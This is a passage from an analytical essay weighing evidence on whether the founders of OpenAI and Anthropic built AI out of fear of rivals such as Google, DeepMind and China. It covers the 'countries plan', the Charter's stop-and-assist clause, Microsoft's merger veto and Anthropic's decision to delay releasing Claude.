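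A foreign government could better explain the third stage. Even that may not have been new. Farrow and Marantz write in their account of OpenAI's beginnings that Altman thought the US government might one day have to take over the laboratory, perhaps moving it to a secure bunker in the desert. In the published copy, several blacked-out lines follow Brockman's list and may explain what he had in mind.

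### A fear of theft

Musk wrote that China would try to get hold of OpenAI's work, a danger that exists only if OpenAI produces something worth taking. This differs slightly from the race argument, which holds that China would build AGI first if OpenAI stayed out. The risk of theft is a reason for better security, for secrecy, or for not building the technology at all. It is a weaker reason for a for-profit company, though a company can keep secrets more easily than a charity that has promised to share its research. A government project could protect those secrets better still, so the fear of theft partly explains Brockman's third stage.

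In July 2017, however, OpenAI published most of what it knew, so nobody had to steal it. In the same July 20 update, Sutskever listed among the week's achievements that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to get its own results. Six months later, Karpathy was still worried that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google. If Musk's warning had changed what the founders did, the first sign should have been that they published less.

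China also disappears from the founders' main letters almost at once. In the negotiation of August and September, the people feared as possible dictators were Hassabis and Musk, and in January 2018 the rival was Google again. Some passages are blacked out, so China may have come up again. But if fear of China had been strong enough to change the laboratory's structure, it would probably have come up more often in a six-week negotiation about that structure.

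### "I've heard things"

In their April 2026 New Yorker article, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, Farrow and Marantz report that in the summer of 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials about an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" in China, and said that his laboratory would need billions in public money to match it. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." Farrow and Marantz discussed the article that month on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

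Altman made the claim at several meetings. After one, he told an official he would follow up with evidence, but he never did. The official looked into it, concluded there was no evidence of such a project, and told the reporters, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Altman says he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly that way.

The official is anonymous and was remembering events from almost nine years earlier. The official's failure to find a secret project does not prove there wasn't one, although an intelligence official is better placed to look than most people. Altman's reply does not rule out that he said something close to what the official remembers. He may have been exaggerating something real, because China did have a national AI plan with target dates, which newspapers reported that July. But the plan as OpenAI summarized it was meant to support farming,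 manufacturing, security and surveillance, which is very different from a crash program to build AGI. If Altman meant that plan, and the meeting took place after it became public, he could have named it.

OpenAI might eventually need billions of dollars, but the computers Sutskever asked for that July would have cost less than $20 million in the first year.

Altman had also changed how he used his favorite comparison, the Manhattan Project. In 2015 he proposed that his own laboratory should be the Manhattan Project, with Google as the company to beat. In 2017 he described China as having the Manhattan Project and OpenAI as trying to catch up. Marantz told WNYC Studios that China is the enemy in the analogy when the subject is national security. Marantz and Farrow report that Altman used the same analogy to argue for caution and international coordination when his listeners were worried about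 safety.

In Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, staff recall that other OpenAI leaders also talked as Altman did, invoking China, Russia and North Korea. These recollections were published in 2025, so they are better evidence that such talk was common than of when it began.

### The countries plan

In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In an early presentation to executives, Hedley outlined how OpenAI might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. One possibility was a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO to make sure AI was deployed safely. Hedley told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

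According to Farrow and Marantz, who cite records from the time and their own interviews, Brockman instead suggested that OpenAI could get rich by setting the great powers, including China and Russia, against each other, possibly in a bidding war. Hedley was aghast. As he remembers it, the executives did not dispute that AI might be the most destructive technology ever invented, and were asking, "what if we sold it to Putin?"

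People at OpenAI came to call this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then its policy director, says Brockman's aim was to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation had to give OpenAI money, because not giving it would be "kind of dangerous". In a made-up example with two governments, each scores 3 if it alone funds OpenAI, 2 if neither does, 1 if both do, and 0 if only the other one does. Each government scores one point more by paying, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore pay and score 1, though both would have scored 2 if neither had paid.

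Founders who make the race argument usually treat the race as a fact they have to accept, but if Clark is right, Brockman was proposing to create one.

A junior researcher remembers hearing the plan at a company meeting and thinking it was insane. Executives discussed it with at least one potential donor, but dropped it later that month after several employees had talked about quitting. Hedley thinks Altman was always more concerned about losing staff than about the chance that the plan might cause a war between great powers.

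Brockman maintains he never seriously considered auctioning AI models to governments. An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that people had "batted around" ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations, "something akin to an International Space Station for AI", and that it was "utterly ridiculous" to describe this as anything more.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's version. In November 2015 Brockman had told Musk that he wanted people in the field to talk about humanity winning, not any one group or company, which fits a plan for cooperation between nations. Clark's version also resembles a shared project more than an auction, because every nation pays and nobody is outbid. The two versions could describe the same proposal, differing over whether a government would pay for a share in something good or out of fear of being left out. Clark has since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI's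 competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his memory. But if the plan was for a cooperative project like a space station, it is hard to explain why employees would threaten to resign over it.

The records could settle much of this. Farrow and Marantz cite them for both Brockman's proposal and the executives' growing excitement about it, but don't quote them, so a reader can't tell whether anyone wrote "bidding war" in 2017 or the phrase came later.

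The story was circulating well before the New Yorker article. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired that year, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had heard it "from multiple people". In his version, quoted in Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*, the leadership had planned "to fund and sell AGI" by getting the governments of the United States, China and Russia to bid against one another. He imagined the leadership telling each government that if it didn't do this, China would. Tech Newsday's *Former OpenAI employee alleges plan for AGI bidding war* (2024) reported the same interview more cautiously, describing a plan that he believed OpenAI had once considered. His account is second-hand, and his informants may have been the same people who later spoke to Farrow and Marantz, so it isn't independent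 confirmation.

After the countries plan collapsed, Altman tried to raise money without naming an enemy. In January 2018 he invited investors and people worried about safety to a hotel in Los Angeles, where he proposed a digital currency "redeemable for the attention of the AGI". According to one of his slides, he wanted as many people as possible on the "good" team. Amodei asked in his notes whether Vladimir Putin would end up owning some of the tokens. He later described OpenAI in this period as "a rotating set of schemes to raise money".

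### When the rival changes and the conclusion does not

The founders named Google as the rival in 2015, China in July 2017, Hassabis in September and Google again the following January. Each time, they concluded that OpenAI had to grow. Since the conclusion stayed the same when the rival changed, the rival may never have been the reason for it.

A defender of the founders can answer that the argument was always about "someone" rather than a particular rival, so applying it to a new rival was not making an excuse. The early letters support this answer. In May 2015 Altman wrote that AI was almost certainly going to happen anyway, before he mentioned Google, and in January 2016 Sutskever worried about an unscrupulous developer he did not name. The general fear is therefore older than the fear of China, and nobody had to invent it in 2017 to replace a rival that was no longer frightening.

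People also often mention different dangers to different audiences. Intelligence officials are responsible for watching foreign governments, so someone who sincerely feared both Google and China would naturally talk to them about China.

But the defense covers only the first premise of the race argument, that somebody will build powerful AI. The second premise, that the likely builder is worse than we are, needs a separate argument for each rival. Musk's complaint about DeepMind was that one owner would hold all the power, which gives no reason to think that a Chinese project would be less careful about accidents. Timing also matters, because a rival one year behind may be a reason to hurry, but one ten years behind leaves plenty of time for safety research. If any rival, however distant, justifies building, then no news about a particular rival can count against it. Unlike a hurricane, a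 rival may also respond to the preparations against it. A government that hears of an American crash program has a reason to start its own.

What the founders proposed to do about each rival would be better evidence. Open publication makes sense against a company that might monopolize AI, secrecy against a thief, and an appeal to one's own government against a foreign one. If the founders' remedy changed with the rival, the rival probably influenced their thinking. Brockman's government project is the best sign of this in 2017. The countries plan, if Hedley remembers it correctly, is strong evidence against such influence, because China and Russia would have been customers, and founders who were building AI to keep it from those governments should not have been willing to sell it to them.

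A founder's mention of a rival is better evidence of worry if he was reacting to news than if he was trying to persuade his listener. Musk wrote to two people whose laboratory he was helping to fund, after reading a real report about China. He may have wanted their support for changing course, but they already agreed with him. His email is therefore fair evidence that he was worried, though the worry came too late to have started the for-profit plan. Altman reportedly made a much stronger claim to people who might release billions of dollars, and could not support it when they asked him to.

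Officials' notes from those meetings would show exactly what Altman claimed and when. It would also help to know whether the official who found no Chinese project ever told him so. A founder who feared such a project should have been relieved by the news, or at least have stopped citing the project. If Altman heard the result and kept making the claim, it would be very hard to believe that fear of China motivated him.

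## 2018 to 2020: the promise to stop competing, and Microsoft's money

About ten weeks after Brockman wrote to Musk that it didn't matter who won if everyone died, OpenAI made a public promise in the same spirit. OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 Charter that it feared the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions." If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

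This is the stop-and-assist clause, also known at OpenAI as "merge and assist". According to Farrow and Marantz, Amodei has said that he started drafting the Charter in early 2018 and argued for the clause over weeks of conversations with Altman and Brockman. He wrote in his notes that OpenAI had needed "a clear statement of what it would do, what it would not do", and of how its existence would make the world better. Amodei is the source for his own role, but Brockman's January letter shows that either the idea had at least one other supporter or Brockman had already heard it from Amodei.

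Altman sent Musk a draft on April 2, and Musk replied within an hour that it sounded fine. The clause in the draft is almost word for word the published one. Musk had left the board by then, but he still feared DeepMind more than any other lab. The promise he was approving might one day oblige OpenAI to help DeepMind. He may have thought DeepMind could never qualify, or he may not have read the draft closely.

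### What the clause asks of a founder

A founder's willingness to stop competing is much better evidence of his motives than anything he writes about Google. A founder who is building AGI only because the likely winner is careless has no reason to continue once a careful laboratory is about to win, but one who wants to build it himself, for the glory, the money or the science, would be giving up what he wanted.

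But in 2018 the promise required no sacrifice from OpenAI, and it appealed to the safety-minded researchers it wanted to hire and keep. Still, it was an odd promise for an ambitious laboratory to make, and it could have done some good if others had believed it. Rivals would have had a reason to be careful, since OpenAI might then have helped them with its staff and computers. The promise might also have made the race less reckless, because teams in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman take more precautions when they mind a rival's success less.

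The wording, however, let OpenAI judge whether a rival had good values, took enough care and was close to succeeding. The suggested trigger also fails to cover the most crowded races, although the clause was supposed to prevent late, close contests. If three careful laboratories each had an independent 40 percent chance of building AGI within two years, none would meet the trigger, but the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent.

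Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI was now publicly asserting what Altman had left as a question in 2015, that joining the race would make the outcome better. This position committed OpenAI to racing until another project qualified for its help.

In 2018 DeepMind was the obvious candidate for assistance. That July, Zilis told Musk about a rumor that some of DeepMind's inner group met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they feared Hassabis would spy on them. She had heard it from Altman and another friend, according to exhibit 819 on Field's list. So three months after promising to assist a value-aligned project, Altman was repeating a story that made the leading project sound unfit for assistance. He may well have believed it, but a founder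 never has to keep such a promise if he can always find a reason to distrust whoever is ahead.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI was already planning to take investors' money when it published the Charter. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had heard about a commercial arm by March 7, 2018, when he emailed colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could then build a "closed, for profit thing on its back." According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Scott testified in May 2026 that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft director. Later in 2018, over dinner with Altman, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company.

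Investors usually dislike hearing that a company may stop competing and help a rival, so including the clause seems braver if OpenAI knew it would soon take on investors. The clause would also have been useful for reassuring employees whose nonprofit was about to have shareholders.

In August Altman sent Musk the terms for investors. They opened with a warning that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Altman wrote that he did not expect to take any shares, because he wasn't doing this for the money and liked having no conflict of interest. He might want some, he said, if OpenAI turned out not to be building AGI but something else valuable. Forgoing shares was a real sacrifice and counts against greed as his motive, but it does not help distinguish fear of Google from a wish to be the person who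 builds AGI.

OpenAI announced the company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. In the draft announcement that Altman showed Musk, OpenAI explained that computing budgets across the field were growing exponentially, so it had needed to expand much faster than planned. It expected to need many billions of dollars, had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit, and feared that an ordinary for-profit company would mean giving up its mission. It therefore invented a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit and the nonprofit would own everything above it. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected later investors to get a lower multiple.

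In the draft, OpenAI named no rival, mentioned other laboratories only as the reason computers cost so much, and did not call any of them careless. This is consistent with Sutskever's 2017 emails, which attributed the need for money to the way AI research worked. It is less consistent with the emails to Musk, which nearly always paired the need for money with a warning about Google.

OpenAI also repeated the Charter's promise in stronger terms, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a competitive race, even if its investors received less or nothing as a result. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put the company's obligation to the Charter ahead of their financial stake.

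Karnofsky, by then a board member, objected that the new structure seriously undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time show that he voted against it, but the official minutes show that he abstained. OpenAI says several employees remember an abstention. He had disliked the idea for years. In September 2017, Zilis reported Altman as saying that Karnofsky was irked by the move toward a for-profit company and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a charity. Donations could probably never have matched Microsoft's investment, but OpenAI did have a donor who might have funded a slower and smaller laboratory.

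### Musk's zero percent

Musk kept writing about Google after he left OpenAI's board. In November 2018 he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the company that makes Dota 2, that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI's ability to find the resources to be an effective counterweight to Google and DeepMind. He had decided to attempt this through Tesla instead, hoping that the billions of dollars a year it had to spend on hardware would give it "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest."

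On December 26 Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, its chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately or should give up. Unfortunately, he wrote, humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. He compared OpenAI to Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, and said Bezos was too vain to see how far it had fallen behind SpaceX.

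Altman asked to meet to discuss how to increase the percentage. He thought OpenAI had a good plan and a good path to the capital but was not moving fast enough, and he added, "None of us want to be Bezos here!" Musk repeated his rule about overestimating competitors and told Altman he was doing the opposite.

The fear in Musk's letter was probably real, because he no longer ran OpenAI and had little to gain by telling its leaders that their work was hopeless. But the remedy he had chosen was again a company that he controlled. If OpenAI had no chance and the future depended on Hassabis, the Charter suggested that OpenAI's people could help DeepMind be careful instead. Neither man raised this option in the published exchange. Perhaps neither thought DeepMind was value-aligned, but if OpenAI's chance was zero percent, it is hard to see what it would have lost by trying.

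Altman was already working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft when Musk sent his letter. He had told Musk about it nine days earlier, and had also said that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. At the time, OpenAI was buying its computing from Google, the company it had been founded to beat. It had turned to Google after Microsoft refused to supply the Dota project on the terms OpenAI wanted. The arrangement was uncomfortable for anyone who thought that Google must not win, but a laboratory that needs so many chips has few suppliers to choose from.

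### Microsoft becomes "very, very worried"

Until 2019 Microsoft's executives wrote about OpenAI mostly as a difficult customer. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, starting with a message that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, sent his team just after OpenAI's launch in December 2015. He had noticed that Amazon's cloud business was among the donors and asked, "Did we get called to participate?" Microsoft won OpenAI's business from Amazon the next year. In 2017 Musk and Altman wanted an enormous number of computers for the Dota project; Musk had spoken of 10,000 servers. The executive Jason Zander replied that the publicity would help but that he would not "take a complete bath" for it.

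Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) describes the email thread from August 2017 to January 2018 in which executives debated such requests. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough toward AGI. Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He worried that OpenAI might turn to a competitor and "storm off to Amazon in a huff", disparaging Microsoft on the way out, but he was not sure that preventing this was worth what OpenAI was asking for.

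Seventeen months later, Scott had changed his mind. On June 12, 2019, he sent Nadella and Bill Gates a four-page email that became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, though most of it is still blacked out. In the exchange, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), Scott admitted that he had been mistaken to be "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed over game-playing stunts. The laboratories had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. When he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training such models, he became "very, very worried."

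His main example was BERT, a Google language model whose largest version had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Microsoft knew the design but needed about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft began, so it had a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. Scott could see the results in Google Search, where a measure of how well it answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points, and in Gmail, where auto-complete was "getting scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

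Nadella forwarded the email the same day to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, calling it a very good explanation of "why I want us to do this". That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion. In the memo, Scott wrote that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft how its cloud needed to change. The companies announced the deal in July. Microsoft got the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and an option to invest another $1 billion.

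Scott feared losing business. In the unredacted passages, he worried about search results and email, not that Google would cause a catastrophe or even that it was careless. The race argument depends on the rival being worse or less careful, and without that premise Scott's concern is about ordinary competition. Confino (2024) wrote in Fortune that Scott feared falling behind in "the AI race", but Musk meant something quite different by "race".

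Scott's email is better evidence of motive, though, than most of what OpenAI's founders wrote about Google. He wrote it just before the decision, to colleagues rather than a donor, and he admitted a mistake. Above all, his view of OpenAI changed after the facts about the rival changed, and he explained which facts. But he had readers to persuade, since Nadella later testified that Gates preferred that Microsoft build its own AI. Nadella's reply also suggests that he already wanted the deal and was glad to have a good argument to show the person in charge of the money.

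On July 14, Hood wrote that OpenAI's cap on profits was larger than 90 percent of public companies, so she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make its real money from cloud computing.

### Amodei's list

Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, had helped pitch the deal to Gates, so he was not against taking Microsoft's money. But many people on his team feared that Microsoft would insert terms that overrode OpenAI's ethical commitments. In the spring of 2019, according to Farrow and Marantz, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the stop-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed to it.

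In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that someone had added a provision giving Microsoft the power to block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he said later. When he took this up with Altman, Altman told him there was no such provision. Amodei then showed him the passage and read it out, and in the end he had another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

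The story comes from more than 200 pages of emails, memos and notes connected with Amodei, which former colleagues had passed around Silicon Valley. He kept the notes for years under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI" and marked them private. Being private makes them more credible, but they also record a growing grievance, and Amodei left in 2020 to start a competitor. Farrow and Marantz also combine the notes with what he remembered later.

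There is independent evidence for the provision. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, describes Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions," including any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it could block any of them alone. There is no such evidence for Altman's denial. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi thinks the episode matters for understanding why Amodei left, and points out that Altman only claims not to remember it.

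Amodei's 80 percent may be too high. The clause required OpenAI to stop competing and start assisting, which a laboratory can do without a merger, for example by no longer training large models and lending out its researchers. But in March OpenAI had told the public that it was willing to merge even if its investors got nothing, and by June its largest investor could block a merger. OpenAI needed the same approval to dissolve the company to help somebody else. Investors in deals of this size normally get a veto over mergers, and Microsoft may never have thought about the Charter when it asked for one. A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company had never rejected a request for approval, but that doesn't show how it would have answered a request to hand its investment to Google, the rival that had made Scott so worried.

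The 2019 negotiation with Microsoft is better evidence of OpenAI's motives than the 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival. OpenAI gave up nothing when it made the promise. Keeping it intact in 2019 might have meant arguing with Microsoft, or perhaps losing a billion dollars, and OpenAI signed the deal instead. Its leaders may have reasoned that without the money they would have no laboratory to offer anyone. Even so, yielding to a careful rival was not their first priority, though it apparently was Amodei's.

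### Altman defends the deal

In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3, OpenAI's newest language model, and Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." Altman texted him in October that he saw no way OpenAI could "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise." He explained that Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, but OpenAI could keep releasing its work independently. Musk answered that it was unwise to be, or appear to be, hypocritical, and that OpenAI should at least change its name.

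Altman wrote this 15 months after the deal to Musk, who had told him in 2018 that OpenAI needed billions to matter beside DeepMind. Musk had used the same idiom about Google that February. Altman had good reason to repeat Musk's own argument to him, so the text is poor evidence of why Altman took the money. But the two had discussed DeepMind and capital before the investment, so Altman didn't invent the argument afterward.

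He emphasized profit instead when he spoke to Microsoft. While negotiating the next investment in February 2021, he told its executives that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". He told each reader about the aim that reader cared about most, though a founder can want both to beat DeepMind and to enrich his investors, and enriching them may be how he pays for competing with DeepMind.

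### What is left of the clause

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the clause's conditions. The clause depends on a careful competitor being close to success, and AGI being near is not enough. Farrow and Marantz read too much into it by suggesting that the time to apply it may have come in June 2025, when Altman wrote of superintelligence that "the takeoff has started." By then, however, several laboratories were near the front of the field, and Amodei, who had argued for the clause, was running one of them.

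The Charter survived OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, when the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object on the condition that the new company commit to using the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain, which criticized the reorganization, compares the old and new structures in a table in its *November update* and lists the stop-and-assist commitment as kept, along with the rest of the Charter. But people familiar with OpenAI's governing documents told Farrow and Marantz that the Charter had been watered down until it meant nothing.

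In April 2026 OpenAI published a newer statement alongside its 2018 charter, Altman's *Our principles* (2026). Altman promised to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", nearly the same words he had drafted for the 2015 launch and then cut. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* noted that he did not promise to step aside for anyone. The nearest equivalent, quoted in Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026), is an expectation that OpenAI will work with governments and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve" serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could involve a pause, but OpenAI and the other projects would then continue. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that five principles guided its work, the same five as in Altman's statement.

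The Charter's promise now has limited legal backing. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must publish the Charter. OpenAI's nonprofit must also give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or move either headquarters out of California. Rewriting the Charter is not among the changes that require this notice.

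## 2020 to 2026: what Anthropic's founders said about why they built

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. He and Sutskever had directed its research, and his teams had built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known. The announcement did not mention a race, and said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research." Altman thanked him and said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship.

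The project became Anthropic, whose beginnings are much harder to examine than OpenAI's because no comparable private correspondence from its founding has become public. Anthropic's seven founders have not sued one another, so no court has made them hand over what they wrote in 2020 about whether to start a company. OpenAI's founders haggle over shares in their emails, and one of them wonders in a diary how to make a billion dollars, whereas Anthropic's founders appear mostly in texts that they or their lawyers prepared for other people to read. If Anthropic's founders look better in this comparison, that may be only because their private emails have not become public.

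The nearest thing to legal discovery at Anthropic came from a lawsuit that a group of authors filed in 2024 over the training of its chatbot, Claude, on pirated books. Anthropic agreed the next year to pay $1.5 billion. In a June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup described how Ben Mann, one of the founders, downloaded a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books in early 2021. He also quoted Amodei as wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. Papers that the court unsealed later describe Project Panama, in which Anthropic bought books in bulk, cut off the spines and scanned the pages. The published papers are about books and do not contain the founders' discussions of whether to start a laboratory or which rival they feared. But they help to date the decision to build, since people collecting training data on that scale in January or February 2021 must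 already have meant to train large models.

### Why they left

In March 2022, Amodei and his sister and co-founder Daniela told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that they had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI and its safety. Amodei later gave a fuller account, quoted by Contrary Research, a firm that profiles technology companies. He said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, some people at OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving as they got more computing power, with "almost no end to this", and that computing power alone would not give a model good values. "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together", he added. Lynskey, in *LLM History Series*, writes that the founders have consistently described a disagreement over how directly safety research should drive decisions about releasing the most advanced models.

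Someone who holds both beliefs, that larger models will be powerful and that nobody knows how to give them good values, could just as well conclude that people should stop making them larger. The founders needed another premise to justify starting a new laboratory, perhaps that others would build such models anyway or that safety research was impossible without having such a model, but Amodei's account doesn't include one.

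The account also leaves out OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Amodei wrote in his private notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." That comes close to the race argument's second premise, that the likely builder is worse than we are. If Amodei wrote it before he left OpenAI, he distrusted a particular rival before he founded Anthropic. Distrusting an employer is a reason to resign, but the published extracts do not show that he thought he had to beat OpenAI, or why he did not take his safety team to DeepMind.

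### A launch without a rival

Anthropic introduced itself on May 28, 2021 as "an AI safety and research company" that had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, who had discussed the dangers of AI with Amodei and Karnofsky in 2011, led the funding round. Amodei said the goal was to make the research advances needed to build more capable, general and reliable AI systems, and then to deploy those systems in a way that benefited people. Anthropic expected to focus on research for the time being. The announcement did not name any rivals or suggest that anyone else was careless.

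Anthropic's legal filings also contain little about an AI race. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, compared the certificates of incorporation that the company filed in Delaware. In the earliest, from 2021, the company's public purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later versions, up to 2024, replace those three kinds of improvement with humanity's long-term benefit. Both wordings commit the company to building advanced AI, so building was part of the plan from the start, despite what the founders told OpenAI about doing less product work.

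The public silence of Anthropic's founders about a rival is weak evidence of whether they already had a race in mind. OpenAI's founders made the race argument to one another in 2015 but left it out of their announcement. If Anthropic's founders also held it, we might put the chance that they would leave it out at 80 percent, because they too had researchers to recruit and former colleagues not to offend. If they did not hold it, they would almost certainly not have mentioned it. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.8, which lowers an even chance that they held it to about 44 percent.

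Tallinn's role is suggestive but not conclusive. In 2011 Tallinn wrote that safety research could help by making somebody more likely to build a friendly AI first, so Amodei knew a version of the argument ten years before Tallinn invested in Anthropic. But many others in their circle also knew it, including some who never built AI.

### The chatbot that stayed private

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude and about 50 employees. *Anthropic*, Singh's profile for the Indian magazine Open, describes a debate on the company's internal chat about whether to release it. Some employees worried that if Claude succeeded, other laboratories would hurry out their own chatbots and spend less time testing them. Amodei shared enough of that fear to hold Claude back. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and other laboratories began to rush anyway. Two years later, Amodei told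 Time about his decision, "I suspect it was the right thing to do."

Anthropic's staff had asked how rivals would respond to a new competitor, a question Altman skipped in 2015. They concluded that their own success could make everybody less careful. A founder who only wanted to build AI and be known for it would probably have released Claude, so the decision to hold it back is the best early evidence that fear of a race affected what Anthropic did.

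The delay in release is limited evidence. The founders can't have known how much they were giving up, because hardly anyone foresaw ChatGPT's success, and OpenAI presented it as a research preview. A company of 50 people also had ordinary reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computers and no experience of serving the public. Anthropic held back only the release, since it had already trained the model and continued to train others. It had also raised $580 million that April, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November.

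According to the race argument, rivals will go ahead whatever a company does. In 2022, Anthropic's cautious employees feared instead that Anthropic's actions would make rivals go faster. Both can be true at different times, but a founder who believes the race argument has much less reason to hold a product back.

### What the public and the investors read in 2023

Anthropic published its founding statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, on March 8, 2023, more than two years after the company was founded. It is the first of the company's main public statements to contain something like the race argument, though only in part. *Core Views* argues, roughly, that safety research needs frontier models, meaning the most capable that anyone has, because some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and researchers cannot study those dangers in small models. It also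 argues that Anthropic must take care not to speed up dangerous technology, but that if the most safety-conscious researchers are too cautious, they will only ever work on systems far behind the frontier.

This is an argument for being close to the leader, much like the one Shane Legg made in 2009. Anthropic wrote that the world needed an institution able both to work with large models and to put safety first, which implies that no existing institution did both. It did not claim that catastrophe would follow if somebody else built powerful AI first. The same text, published a little over three months after ChatGPT's release, contains the earliest public explanation of the 2022 decision. Anthropic wrote that it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and was now releasing it because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic formally introduced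 Claude within a week. By then, according to Singh, partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had been testing it for months.

In April, TechCrunch reported on a document Anthropic had prepared for investors in its next funding round. The company planned to build a model ten times more capable than any that existed, and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months. It believed that the companies training the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

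Someone who feared a careless winner could believe that sentence and be frightened by it. An investor would read it as a promise of a lasting monopoly for those who invested in time. Because it was written for people with money to invest, and a startup that wanted only profit would have written the same thing, it is almost no evidence of whether fear or profit motivated the company. Its effect on people who believed it matters more. Telling investors that it will soon be too late to catch up gives every other company a reason to race, which Anthropic had tried to avoid the year before by keeping Claude private.

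Anthropic did not hold back from pushing the frontier for much longer. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and said the model outperformed its peers on most common tests. People on LessWrong then recalled that Amodei had told Dustin Moskovitz, one of the 2021 investors, that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. This account is second-hand and describes a stated intention, not a binding commitment, but it agrees with what *Core Views* had said about the gap.

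### An exception in the promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made a more formal promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with what the models could do. As with OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, a founder who cared only about winning would have had little reason to make this promise.

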